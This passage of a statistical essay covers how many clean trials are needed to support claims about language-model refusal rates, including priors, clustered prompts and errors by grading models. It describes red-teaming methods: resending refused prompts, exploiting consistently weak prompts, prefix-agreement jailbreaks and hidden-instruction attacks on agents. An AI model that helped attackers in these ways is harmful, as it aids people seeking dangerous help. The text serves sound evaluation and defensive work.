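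The same method corrects the 16-trial result. If an assessor gives "never fails" a probability of one half but doesn't specify how the other half is spread, the least favourable prior puts all of that half on a failure rate just above 1 percent. Supporting the claim then takes 293 trials without a failure.

### Worst for which claim?

No single prior is the worst for every question. After 298 clean trials, an assessor who put half the prior on "never fails" might want to know the chance that the next 300 trials will also be clean. The least favourable alternative is now a failure rate of about 0.3 percent, which is low enough to be compatible with a clean first run but high enough to put a second one at risk. With that alternative, the chance of a second clean run is about 83 percent. A rate just above 1 percent, the worst case for the other claim, would have given 95 percent. Zhao and colleagues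 warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question always gives an answer that is too optimistic.

A single failure can also reduce the guaranteed chance of another refusal to zero, even after thousands of refusals. The failure rules out a model that never fails. If the assessor has said nothing about how bad an imperfect model might be, the least favourable prior then puts the remaining weight on a model that fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad (2025) defend this result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, arguing that it shows which unfavourable conclusions the stated beliefs and the evidence have not excluded.

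Salako and Muhammad also measured how much the required testing depends on the complete prior curve, beyond the beliefs behind it. With a uniform prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure before there is a 99 percent probability that it will handle the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a failure rate below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior with those three probabilities requires 46,861 demands. An assessor who could justify only the three probabilities, but used the uniform curve for convenience, would therefore stop after about a tenth of the tests needed.

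If the software fails once, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. If the upper boundary is looser than about one in 4,600, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

### Evidence from earlier models

Most new models replace one that the developer has already tested. The simplest way to use the old results is to discount them. If each old trial counts as a tenth, the old model's 20 failures and 2,000 refusals become a Beta(2, 200) prior, and the claim needs 272 clean trials on the new model. If the old trials count in full, it needs about 765. Giving the old record more weight makes it harder to show that the new model does better, because the old model failed about 1 percent of the time, right at the limit.

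Applying a discount means assuming that the old and new models behave similarly, without specifying how confident the developer is in that assumption. Zhao and colleagues make this confidence explicit. In their example, an old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim for that version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99 percent confidence, it needs 19 million miles of testing, and at 80 percent, 170 million.

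Their formula gives similar proportions for refusals. Suppose the assessor was 90 percent confident that the old model failed on at most one request in 1,000, and the old model then passed 83 trials. The new model needs 24 trials without a failure if the assessor is 99 percent confident that it is no worse than the old one, and 218 if the assessor is 80 percent confident.

The second figure is well above 83, but that does not mean the developer should ignore the old model and start again. The 83 trials were enough only because of the strong prior belief about the old model. The assessor has a weaker belief about the new model, which is that it is probably no worse than the old one.

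A longer clean record for the old model can increase the number of tests the new model needs. If the old model had passed 1,000 trials, the new one would need nearly 300 for 80 percent confidence. A run that long suggests that the old model may be almost perfect. The worst case is then that the old model was excellent and the new one is just above the limit, and more tests of the old model cannot rule that out.

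Old results also lose relevance when developers change the filters around a model or when users change what they ask.

### A range of priors for language models

Conservative Bayesian inference reports only the worst end of the range, while the HIP-LLM method reports both ends. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. It uses imprecise probability, which replaces a single prior with a set of priors. The assessor gives a range for each number that shapes the prior, and the method calculates the lowest and highest posterior that those ranges allow.

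If a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses, the single prior Beta(2, 2) gives an average estimate of 0.36 for the chance of heads. If each number in the prior can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate becomes a range, and its width shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. The paper gives this range as 0.31 to 0.38, but the extreme priors, Beta(1, 3) and Beta(3, 1), give 0.29 and 0.43.

HIP-LLM also divides a model's tasks into domains and subdomains. Python and C++ might be subdomains of coding, and law a separate domain. Subdomains in one domain share a prior, so good results in Python raise the expected success rate in C++, especially if the assessor has few C++ results. The method treats domains as independent, so coding results don't change the expected success rate in law. It then combines the rates, weighting each by how often users bring that kind of task. For refusals, an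 assessor could treat several types of chemical weapon as subdomains and ransomware as a separate domain.

The calculation can give either a failure rate or the probability that the model completes a stated number of future tasks without failing. It assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks.

### Can a developer choose a flattering prior?

If the prior can change the required number of trials from 814 to 16, a developer could choose the prior that makes its model look best. Eagle discusses the more general objection that Bayesian methods make the support for a hypothesis arbitrary, and considers the choice of a starting point the most significant obstacle for any broadly Bayesian account of evidence.

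A prior is easier to defend if it comes with reasons. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that Bayesian estimates are only as reliable as their representation of what the assessor knew. A developer who uses Beta(2, 200) can publish the earlier model's results and explain the discount, but one who gives "never fails" a probability of one half would struggle to offer similar support.

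Developers can also report results for several priors, so that readers can find the one closest to their own view. For the four beta priors, the probability that θ is below 0.01 is:

| Prior | After 100 clean trials | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 84% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Sceptical | 5% | 37% | 98.5% |
| Earlier model | 80% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

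A developer who published only the Jeffreys result after 300 trials would report a 99 percent probability that the claim is true, while a sceptic with the same data would still think it was probably false. Publishing the whole column prevents this, but the developer still has to choose which priors to include. Including only optimistic priors would be as misleading as reporting just one, and including every possible prior would give a range from 0 to 100 percent whatever the test results. The range should at least include a prior that a critic of the model would accept.

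The last column supports another common reply, that enough data overwhelm the prior. After 1,000 trials without a failure, all four assessors agree. This also happens when the model sometimes fails. After 50 failures in 10,000 trials, each assessor's average estimate of the failure rate lies between 0.50 and 0.55 percent. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that collecting only a few responses per prompt across a whole benchmark did not make its estimates more sensitive to the prior.

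Test data can outweigh the prior when the real trials greatly outnumber the imaginary ones in the prior and the test can distinguish between the competing failure rates. A run with no failures often meets neither condition. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out that when a test may produce no failures, its conclusions can be "seriously sensitive" to the assumptions in the prior.

Kaur shows that when failures are rare, a test run without any can barely change an assessor's opinion. Suppose an unsafe model would fail once in 1,000 requests and a safe one once in 2,000. If a model refuses all 520 test prompts, the odds that it is the safe one are multiplied by only 1.3. An assessor who started with a 10 percent probability that the model is safe ends at about 13 percent, and one who started at 90 percent ends at about 92, so they disagree almost as much as before.

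Kaur's template for reporting test results therefore asks developers to state their prior odds. The prior has a large effect even when failures are more common. The regulator who needed 458 clean trials to decide between failure rates of 1 and 0.5 percent started from even odds. The regulator would have needed 21 trials starting from odds of nine to one in favour of the safe model, and 894 starting from nine to one against it.

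No amount of data can correct a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero. Two assessors who disagree about whether "never fails" is possible will still disagree after a billion refusals. Both will agree that failures are extremely rare, but one will be almost certain that the model never fails, while the other will still give that a probability of zero.

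## Repeated and related prompts as evidence

All the calculations so far count every refusal as a separate piece of evidence, whatever the prior. This is correct only if the trials are independent, meaning that for a model with a given failure rate, the result of one trial does not help predict the result of another.

Developers often break this condition for good reasons. They send the same prompt several times because a model's answers vary, and they fill one template with the names of fifty chemicals because good prompts take time to write. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others, so the others add less evidence than unrelated prompts would. Zhao lists conversation history and the shared state of the service as further reasons to doubt independence, and warns that 2,000 dependent observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

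### Thirty prompts, 300 refusals

Suppose a developer picks 30 harmful prompts at random from the population named in the claim and sends each one ten times. The model refuses all 300 times. If these were 300 independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1 percent.

Now suppose that the prompt alone decides the outcome, so the model either always refuses a given prompt or never does. The first response to each prompt then settles the matter, and the other nine are copies. The developer has only 30 trials, and the bound is

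1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 percent. A model that fails on one prompt in 20 would pass this test about 21 percent of the time. It would pass 300 independent trials about once in five million attempts.

Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure where with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), which is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster. Here a cluster is the set of responses to one prompt, but it could also be all the prompts built from one template. If ρ is 0, the responses are independent, and if ρ is 1, they always agree. For in-between values, the chance that a second response fails, given that the first one did, is

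θ + ρ(1 − θ)

If the failure rate is 1 percent and ρ is 0.1, then after one failure, another response to the same prompt has a 10.9 percent chance of failing. That is about eleven times the chance for a response to a random prompt.

Differences between prompts are not a problem if the developer sends each prompt only once. Even if the model always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest, each new prompt drawn at random has a 1 percent chance of producing a failure, independently of the others. Sending 300 different prompts once each therefore gives better evidence about the overall failure rate than sending 30 prompts ten times each.

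### The design effect

The usual correction for clustering comes from the variance of the observed failure rate. In a cluster of m trials, each trial has a variance of θ(1 − θ), and each pair of trials has a covariance of ρθ(1 − θ). Adding these up gives the variance of the cluster's average:

θ(1 − θ) / m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part outside the brackets is what independent trials would give. The part inside is called the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

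With ten responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so supporting "at least 99 percent" takes about 568 trials (299 × 1.9) instead of 299. Kaur also considers clusters of 25 with the same correlation. These have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29 percent of the number of trials.

Sending the same prompts more often soon adds little evidence. As m grows, the effective number of trials per prompt approaches 1/ρ, which is ten when ρ is 0.1. Thirty prompts can then never be equivalent to more than 300 independent trials, however many times the developer sends each one.

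A small correlation also matters if the clusters are large. With 100 responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, so the developer needs almost twice as many trials.

### Modelling the prompts directly

The figure of 568 is approximate because the design effect describes how much the observed rate varies, whereas a bound from a test run with no failures depends on the probability of seeing none. Kaur therefore calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula a "first-order heuristic" and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

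In a beta-binomial model, each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) curve. The responses to a prompt are independent once that rate is fixed. The curve's average, a / (a + b), is the overall failure rate θ, and its spread determines the correlation:

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

An average of 1 percent and a ρ of 0.1 give Beta(0.09, 8.91). The probability that the model refuses one randomly drawn prompt ten times in a row is then

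b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 9)/(a + b + 9) ≈ 0.932

If the responses were independent, the chance that all ten responses to a prompt are clean would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Clustering makes a clean run at least as likely, because the failures fall on fewer prompts and leave more prompts clean. The developer needs 43 prompts, or 430 trials, to bring the chance of a clean run below 5 percent, since 0.932⁴³ is just under 0.05. This is well below 568 trials.

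| ρ, with ten trials per prompt | Clean trials needed, by design effect | Clean trials needed, by beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 568 | 430 |
| 0.3 | 1,106 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 1,645 | 1,030 |
| 1 | 2,990 | 2,990 |

The beta-binomial model assumes that failure rates follow a beta curve. Two AI models can have the same average failure rate and the same ρ but spread their failures differently across prompts. If about 9 percent of prompts fail 10.9 percent of the time and the rest never fail, ρ is again 0.1, but the test needs 470 clean trials. If one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others fail 0.9 percent of the time, the test needs 330. These are the extremes for an average of 1 percent and a ρ of 0.1, so the design effect is too cautious here whatever the shape of the curve.

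The developer can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because such a run doesn't show whether failures cluster. The developer has to estimate it from tests of earlier models or from a harder set of prompts, or assume a pessimistic value. Suppose the developer sent 300 prompts ten times each to an earlier model, and it failed 20 times. Then ρ is close to 0 if the failures came from 20 different prompts, and close to 1 if two prompts failed all ten times.

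A hierarchical model treats a and b as unknown and gives them their own priors. It can also include several levels of clustering, such as responses to the same prompt, prompts from the same template and templates on the same subject. The HIP-LLM method uses a similar structure for domains and subdomains. However, these models need failures to estimate ρ, so after a run with none, their results depend heavily on the prior for ρ.

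For tests with enough clustering to matter, Kaur recommends publishing both the exact interval for the raw counts and an interval from either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a regression method that adjusts its margins of error for clustering. The exact interval should not be calculated from the effective sample size, because that figure is usually not a whole number and is not a count of actual trials.

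### Four prompts out of 328

Repeated sampling can make a published figure ambiguous. Kaur examines an early example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported that in four cases it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial, Kaur calculates an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts with such a response.

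But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses. Each of the four cases is a prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as a case whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there could have been from 4 to 20 harmful responses. The observed failure rate per response would then be between 0.24 and 1.2 percent, so a reader cannot tell whether it was below 1 percent.

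Kaur argues that the rate per response is more relevant to a claim about deployment, since users receive responses rather than prompts. The card also reports that about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. This suggests that failures cluster by prompt, because a model that failed on 1 percent of responses independently of the prompt would rarely fail two or three times out of five on the same one. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would have shown both the rate per response and how much the failures cluster.

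### One average, different risks

Clustering also affects what happens after release. A user who gets a refusal can retry the same prompt, and an attacker can automate this. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends on how the failures are spread across prompts, even if the average failure rate is fixed.

Suppose the average is 1 percent and an attacker keeps resending one harmful prompt drawn at random:

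| How failures are spread | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1 percent of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Beta curve with ρ = 0.1 | 1% | 7% | 21% | 35% |
| One prompt in ten fails 10 percent of the time | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| One prompt in 100 always fails | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If every prompt has the same 1 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who keeps resending prompts will eventually get help with anything, so a limit on repeated attempts would help. If the failures all come from 1 percent of prompts, resending a refused prompt is pointless, but anyone who knows one of the bad prompts can use it every time. In that case, the developer should find the bad prompts and train the model to refuse them.

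In all four cases, an attacker who tries 100 different prompts drawn at random has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers are likely to reword a refused request rather than resend it unchanged or pick another at random, so their chances depend on how often rewording a request changes the outcome.

Some developers now report how often attacks succeed over several attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives results from the security company Gray Swan on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5 percent, averaged across scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks test whether an agent obeys hidden instructions rather than whether a model refuses a user's harmful request, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals.

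The 8.5 percent alone doesn't determine how often a single attempt succeeds. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the rate per attempt would be about 0.6 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.006

If 8.5 percent of the scenarios always failed and the others never did, the rate per attempt would also be 8.5 percent. The true average must lie between these values. OpenAI's chart also shows the success rates within one and ten attempts, which helps distinguish the two cases. If success rises steeply with more attempts, retrying is effective, but if it barely rises, most of the risk comes from a few weak scenarios.

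In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, reported in the same system card, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, averaged over single queries, up from 96.23 percent. This does not contradict the 8.5 percent, which comes from a test that used different attacks and counted sets of 15 attempts.

### Measuring each prompt

A developer has to send each prompt many times and keep the results separate to find out how failures are spread across prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* does this by giving each prompt its own refusal rate and beta posterior. Simulated draws from these posteriors give the average refusal rate, the number of prompts above a chosen refusal rate, and the refusal rate of the worst prompt, each with its uncertainty.

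The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Each prompt also told the model to begin its answer with a sentence agreeing to the request. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95 percent of the time. Yet there was a 90 percent probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2 percent of the time. An attacker who kept sending that prompt would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt, and a high average refusal rate would not reveal this.

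Running the same prompts only once overstated how reliably the model refused them. The researchers compared the number of prompts the model refused in one run with the number it refused more than 95 percent of the time. They estimated a probability of less than one in 100 million that the second number was as high as the first. The first number is higher partly because it includes prompts the model refuses less consistently. For example, a prompt that the model refuses only 60 percent of the time will usually pass a single run.

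Showing that *every* prompt has a refusal rate of at least 99 percent would take far more trials than showing that the average rate is that high. With the Jeffreys prior, which the researchers used for each prompt, a single prompt needs about 190 refusals in a row, so a hundred prompts would need about 19,000.

To reduce the number of responses needed, the researchers tried choosing each prompt adaptively. After every response, their algorithm estimates which prompt would most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold, and samples that one next. On two tests of AI agents, this cut the number of responses needed by 43 to 44 percent. On JailbreakBench, it brought no significant reduction at a threshold of 95 percent, because almost every prompt needed many trials to show that it was above such a high threshold. At thresholds of 80 percent or lower, the reduction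 was 54 to 84 percent. A developer checking for refusal rates of 99 percent therefore cannot count on a large reduction.

The resulting posteriors describe only the 100 prompts in the test, so they measure what NIST calls benchmark accuracy rather than generalized accuracy. The method also treats the prompts as independent, so it does not account for shared templates.

### What a hundred repeats can reveal

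*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from the stress tests that engineers run on electronics. Four models answered 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. At temperature zero, each model answered every prompt three times in a shallow test and 100 times in a deep test, which produced 9,000 responses per model.

In the shallow test, two open models had almost the same safety score, 0.978 for Google's Gemma 3N and 0.989 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In the deep test, their failure rates were 19.5 and 7.8 percent. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can miss large differences between models.

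However, sampling depth can't explain most of this gap. On the same 90 prompts, three responses per prompt estimate the same average as 100, only with more noise. Broadwater's scoring gives half credit for hedging without a clear refusal, so Gemma's results with 100 responses per prompt correspond to a score of about 0.88. Chance alone would be very unlikely to raise that to 0.978 in a sample of 270 responses. The two tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the responses were generated or judged.

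The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater's broad definition includes gibberish and responses that avoid the request without explicitly refusing it. If only responses with harmful content count, Gemma failed 5.4 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3 percent. Most of GPT-OSS's failures under the broad definition were gibberish.

Deep sampling does show how many prompts can fail at all. A prompt that fails 2 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance of passing three trials in a row but only a 13 percent chance of passing 100. As expected, all four models had fewer prompts with no failures in the deep test. But a prompt that passes 100 independent trials could still fail nearly 3 percent of the time, by the usual 95 percent confidence bound.

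Broadwater also warns that even repeated responses to one prompt may not be fully independent, because temporary conditions on the company's servers can affect several of them at once. The binomial formula may therefore understate the uncertainty in a failure rate estimated from 100 responses collected within a minute. Spreading the trials over several days would reduce this risk.

### When independence itself is uncertain

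The corrections so far require a value for ρ, or at least a prior for it. An assessor might believe that the trials are probably independent but be unable to rule out dependence. Salako and Zhao (2022) address this kind of doubt in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* by extending conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst conclusion that the assessor's stated beliefs allow.

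Their model has two unknowns. One is the failure rate θ, and the other is λ (lambda), the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of a clean run of n trials is:

(1 − θ) × (1 − (1 − λ)θ / (1 − θ))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals θ, the trials are independent and this reduces to (1 − θ)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every trial repeats the result of the first, so the probability of a run with no failures is 1 − θ however long the run is. A model with a failure rate of just over 1 percent would then pass a test of any length almost 99 percent of the time.

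Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a model fails on at most one request in 1,000. If the trials are certainly independent, 83 refusals in a row raise the guaranteed probability of "at least 99 percent" to 95 percent. Now suppose the assessor also gives a 5 percent probability to positive correlation, without saying how strong it is or which failure rates go with it. In the worst case, that 5 percent belongs to a model just above the 1 percent limit whose trials all repeat the first result. The guaranteed probability then changes as follows:

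| Clean trials | If the trials are certainly independent | With a 5 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 95% | 92% |
| 220 | 99% | 93% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 47% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 11% |

With the doubt included, the guaranteed probability peaks at about 93 percent and never reaches 95. Each further refusal then lowers it towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens for any continuous prior on the failure rate if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation. The possibility of negative correlation, where a failure makes the next trial less likely to fail, has almost no effect.

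The decline follows from comparing the two explanations. A model that fails once in 1,000 independent requests has less than a 1 percent chance of refusing 5,000 in a row, while a worse model whose results repeat has about a 99 percent chance. A test that keeps giving the same result therefore explains a very long clean run much better. This is a worst case, not a forecast. An assessor who can justify more specific beliefs, for example that correlation is no more likely in bad models than in good ones, will get a less pessimistic answer.

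Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find two situations in which the guaranteed probability need not collapse, one of which is when the system might be perfect. If the assessor in the example assigned the 90 percent to a model that never fails, the probability would level off at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 95 percent, because a perfect model explains an endless run without failures as well as a repeating test does. Few assessors could justify that much confidence in a language model.

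The system may instead fail sometimes. In an example with driverless cars, a record with a few fatal failures among many successful miles can eventually give more confidence than a record with none. An isolated failure followed by a long series of successes is evidence that later results don't just repeat earlier ones. Each additional failure still requires much more testing, especially if the failures are consecutive.

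The main weakness of this approach for language models is that it accounts only for correlation between consecutive trials. If a developer sends 30 prompts ten times each in random order, responses to the same prompt will be scattered through the test, and this approach will miss much of the clustering. A beta-binomial model handles that case better because it groups the responses by prompt.

A long run without observed failures can also occur for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Salako and Zhao give the examples of unusually easy test cases and a checking procedure that misses failures. More trials of the same kind cannot rule out either explanation.

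## Errors in judging whether the model refused

All the calculations so far assume that the count of failures is correct. But in most refusal tests, another language model grades the responses, because people cannot read tens of thousands of them, and some of its verdicts are wrong. Zhao distinguishes actual failures from judgements about whether the model failed, and warns that errors in those judgements can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

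### Missed failures and false alarms

A grader can pass a response that gives harmful help, which is a missed failure, or flag a response that gives none, which is a false alarm. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of real refusals that it passes.

The flagged rate, p, combines correct flags and false alarms:

p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × (1 − c)

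Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1 percent, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent. In 10,000 trials, the model will fail to refuse about 100 times. The grader will catch about 80 of these failures and miss about 20. It will also wrongly flag about 50 of the 9,900 refusals. The measured failure rate will then be about 1.3 percent, and about 38 percent of the flags will be false.

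### When false alarms outnumber failures

As failures become rarer, the grader has fewer to catch. The number of refusals hardly changes, so neither does the number of false alarms. For the same grader:

| True failure rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 0.58% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 98% |
| 0 | 0.50% | 100% |

When the true failure rate is below about 0.6 percent, most of the responses the grader flags as failures are actually refusals, so the flagged rate mainly reflects the grader's errors. If a developer cut the true failure rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, the flagged rate would fall only from 0.58 to 0.51 percent.

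Requiring a run with no flags would therefore reject good models. Even a model that never fails has only a 22 percent chance of finishing 299 trials without a flag from this grader. Veterinarians have the same problem when trying to show that a herd is free of disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that allows a stated number of positive tests. With this grader, a developer could run 1,000 trials and accept up to six flags. A model with a 1 percent failure rate would then pass about 3 percent of the time, and one that never fails would pass 76 percent of the time.

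People can also check every flag, which is feasible for 130 flags in 10,000 trials. If the reviewers are right, this removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the missed failures. Reviewers would have to read about 490 passed responses to find each missed failure.

### A clean run of 598

Suppose that people check the flags, so there are no false alarms, but the grader misses half of all failures. A model that fails 1 percent of the time then produces a confirmed failure in only 0.5 percent of trials. For 95 percent confidence, a clean run has to satisfy:

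(1 − 0.5 × 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If the grader detects only half of the failures, the test needs 598 trials instead of the 299 needed with a perfect grader. When failures are rare, dividing 299 by the grader's sensitivity (the share of failures it detects) gives nearly the right number.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model grading AI agents on customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If a grader catches 20 percent of failures to refuse, supporting a refusal rate of "at least 99 percent" would take 1,497 trials without a flag.

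### How well graders agree with people

The safety organisation FAR.AI checked its grader on 600 attempts to jailbreak leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader agreed with human labels 89.0 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless responses and missed 23.6 percent of the harmful ones, with the share missed ranging from 11.4 percent in cybersecurity to 33 percent in biology. If a grader with the overall error rates scored a model that fails 1 percent of the time, it would flag about 3 percent of responses, three quarters of them wrongly.

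*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, found almost the same agreement, 90.8 percent of 500 responses, but mostly the opposite kind of error. Its grader raised 43 false alarms and missed only three failures. The agreement rate alone does not show which kind of error a grader tends to make.

Agreement is also a poor measure when failures are rare. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, a grader that passes every response will agree with people 99 percent of the time and catch nothing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

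κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A grader that passes everything has a kappa of zero. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-message jailbreaks, one grader agreed with people on 79 percent of responses from the model Qwen3-8B, but its kappa was only 0.12. Kappa doesn't show which error is more common, so a developer should publish sensitivity and specificity separately.

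How researchers choose the responses for people to label affects both figures. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 10,000 responses as failures, 95 of them correctly, and 99 of the 9,900 it passes are also failures. It catches 95 of 194 failures, a sensitivity of 49 percent. If people label all the flagged responses but only 100 of the passed ones, they will find about one missed failure alongside the 95 caught, and the sensitivity will appear to be 99 percent. Timm and colleagues balanced two thirds of their sample between flagged and passed responses, so their grader may miss more than 23.6 percent of failures where flags are less common than in the sample. They also re-examined only the cases where the grader and the human labels disagreed, which could only raise the agreement.

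*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the least favourable results. The researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 human labels for the responses. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used safety graders often did little better than guessing. For some types of request the graders were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so agreement between graders cannot replace human labels. But another grader had already flagged every response in the collection, which made these cases unusually hard. The study doesn't measure how well graders recognise plain refusals.

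Human labels are not perfect either. When two of FAR.AI's annotators labelled the same responses, their kappa was 0.80.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, solving the equation for θ gives the true failure rate:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the example grader, this is (0.01295 + 0.995 − 1) / 0.795, or 1 percent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The correction works only if s + c is greater than 1, which means the grader flags real failures more often than it flags refusals.

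The correction gives a negative failure rate if the flagged rate is below the grader's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count similar comments in peer reviews, replaced negative estimates with zero. If a developer does the same, the zero is not evidence that the model never fails. The batch with 23 confirmed defects had no flags, so the correction could not have given a rate above zero there either.

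In practice, the developer has to estimate s and c from a calibration set, a limited number of responses that people have labelled. A Bayesian treats those labels as further data:

posterior(θ, s, c) ∝ prior(θ, s, c) × P(flags in the test | θ, s, c) × P(grader's verdicts on the calibration set | s, c)

Averaging over s and c then gives the posterior for θ.

A dispute about coronavirus shows how much such errors can matter. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5 percent) were positive. After adjusting for the make-up of their sample, they estimated that between 2.5 and 4.2 percent of residents had been infected. In earlier checks, the test had given two false positives in 401 samples without antibodies and detected 103 of 122 samples with them. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown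 specificity and sensitivity*, combined the survey and both checks in one model with uniform priors and got an interval of 0 to 1.8 percent for the share infected. Two false positives in 401 are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.8 percent, which could account for every positive test in the survey.

### A limit that more prompts cannot lower

Sending more prompts makes the flagged rate more precise but gives no further information about the grader's errors. Suppose the developer has run so many trials that the flagged rate is known to be exactly 1.295 percent, and that the sensitivity is known to be exactly 80 percent. Only the false-alarm rate is uncertain, and the developer estimates it from refusals that people have labelled. With uniform priors, the 95 percent credible interval for θ is:

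| Refusals labelled by people | False alarms among them | Interval for the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.1 to 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.2 to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.8 to 1.1% |

With 1,000 labelled refusals, even a billion more prompts would not show whether the model fails less than 1 percent of the time.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. With n test responses, m₀ labelled refusals and m₁ labelled failures, it is approximately:

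[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Testing more prompts reduces only the part of the uncertainty that is divided by n. When failures are rare, uncertainty about specificity usually matters most, because (1 − θ)² is close to 1 and θ² is close to 0. For the example grader, the best split of the human labels has more than ten refusals for each failure.

Since the method needs human labels anyway, a developer could ignore the grader and estimate the failure rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance. The same is true of the example grader at a failure rate of 1 percent, where human labels on a random sample of trials give a slightly more precise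 estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction, even with unlimited prompts.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the failure rate that people find in a random sample, then adjusts it according to whether the grader flags more or fewer responses in the whole test than in the sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a refined version, PPI++, performs better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when graders are poor. With the example grader and unlimited prompts, it would need about half as many human labels as human grading alone. But Lee and colleagues point out that the method is biased if failures are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test, whereas Rogan–Gladen requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both.

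### Using one model's labels for another

That requirement is hard to meet for a model that rarely fails. At a failure rate of 1 percent, people would have to read about 10,000 random responses to find 100 failures. The developer will probably measure sensitivity on failures from older or deliberately jailbroken models instead. The new model may fail in ways the grader recognises less often, or on different subjects. The share of harmful responses that FAR.AI's grader missed was almost three times as large in biology as in cybersecurity.

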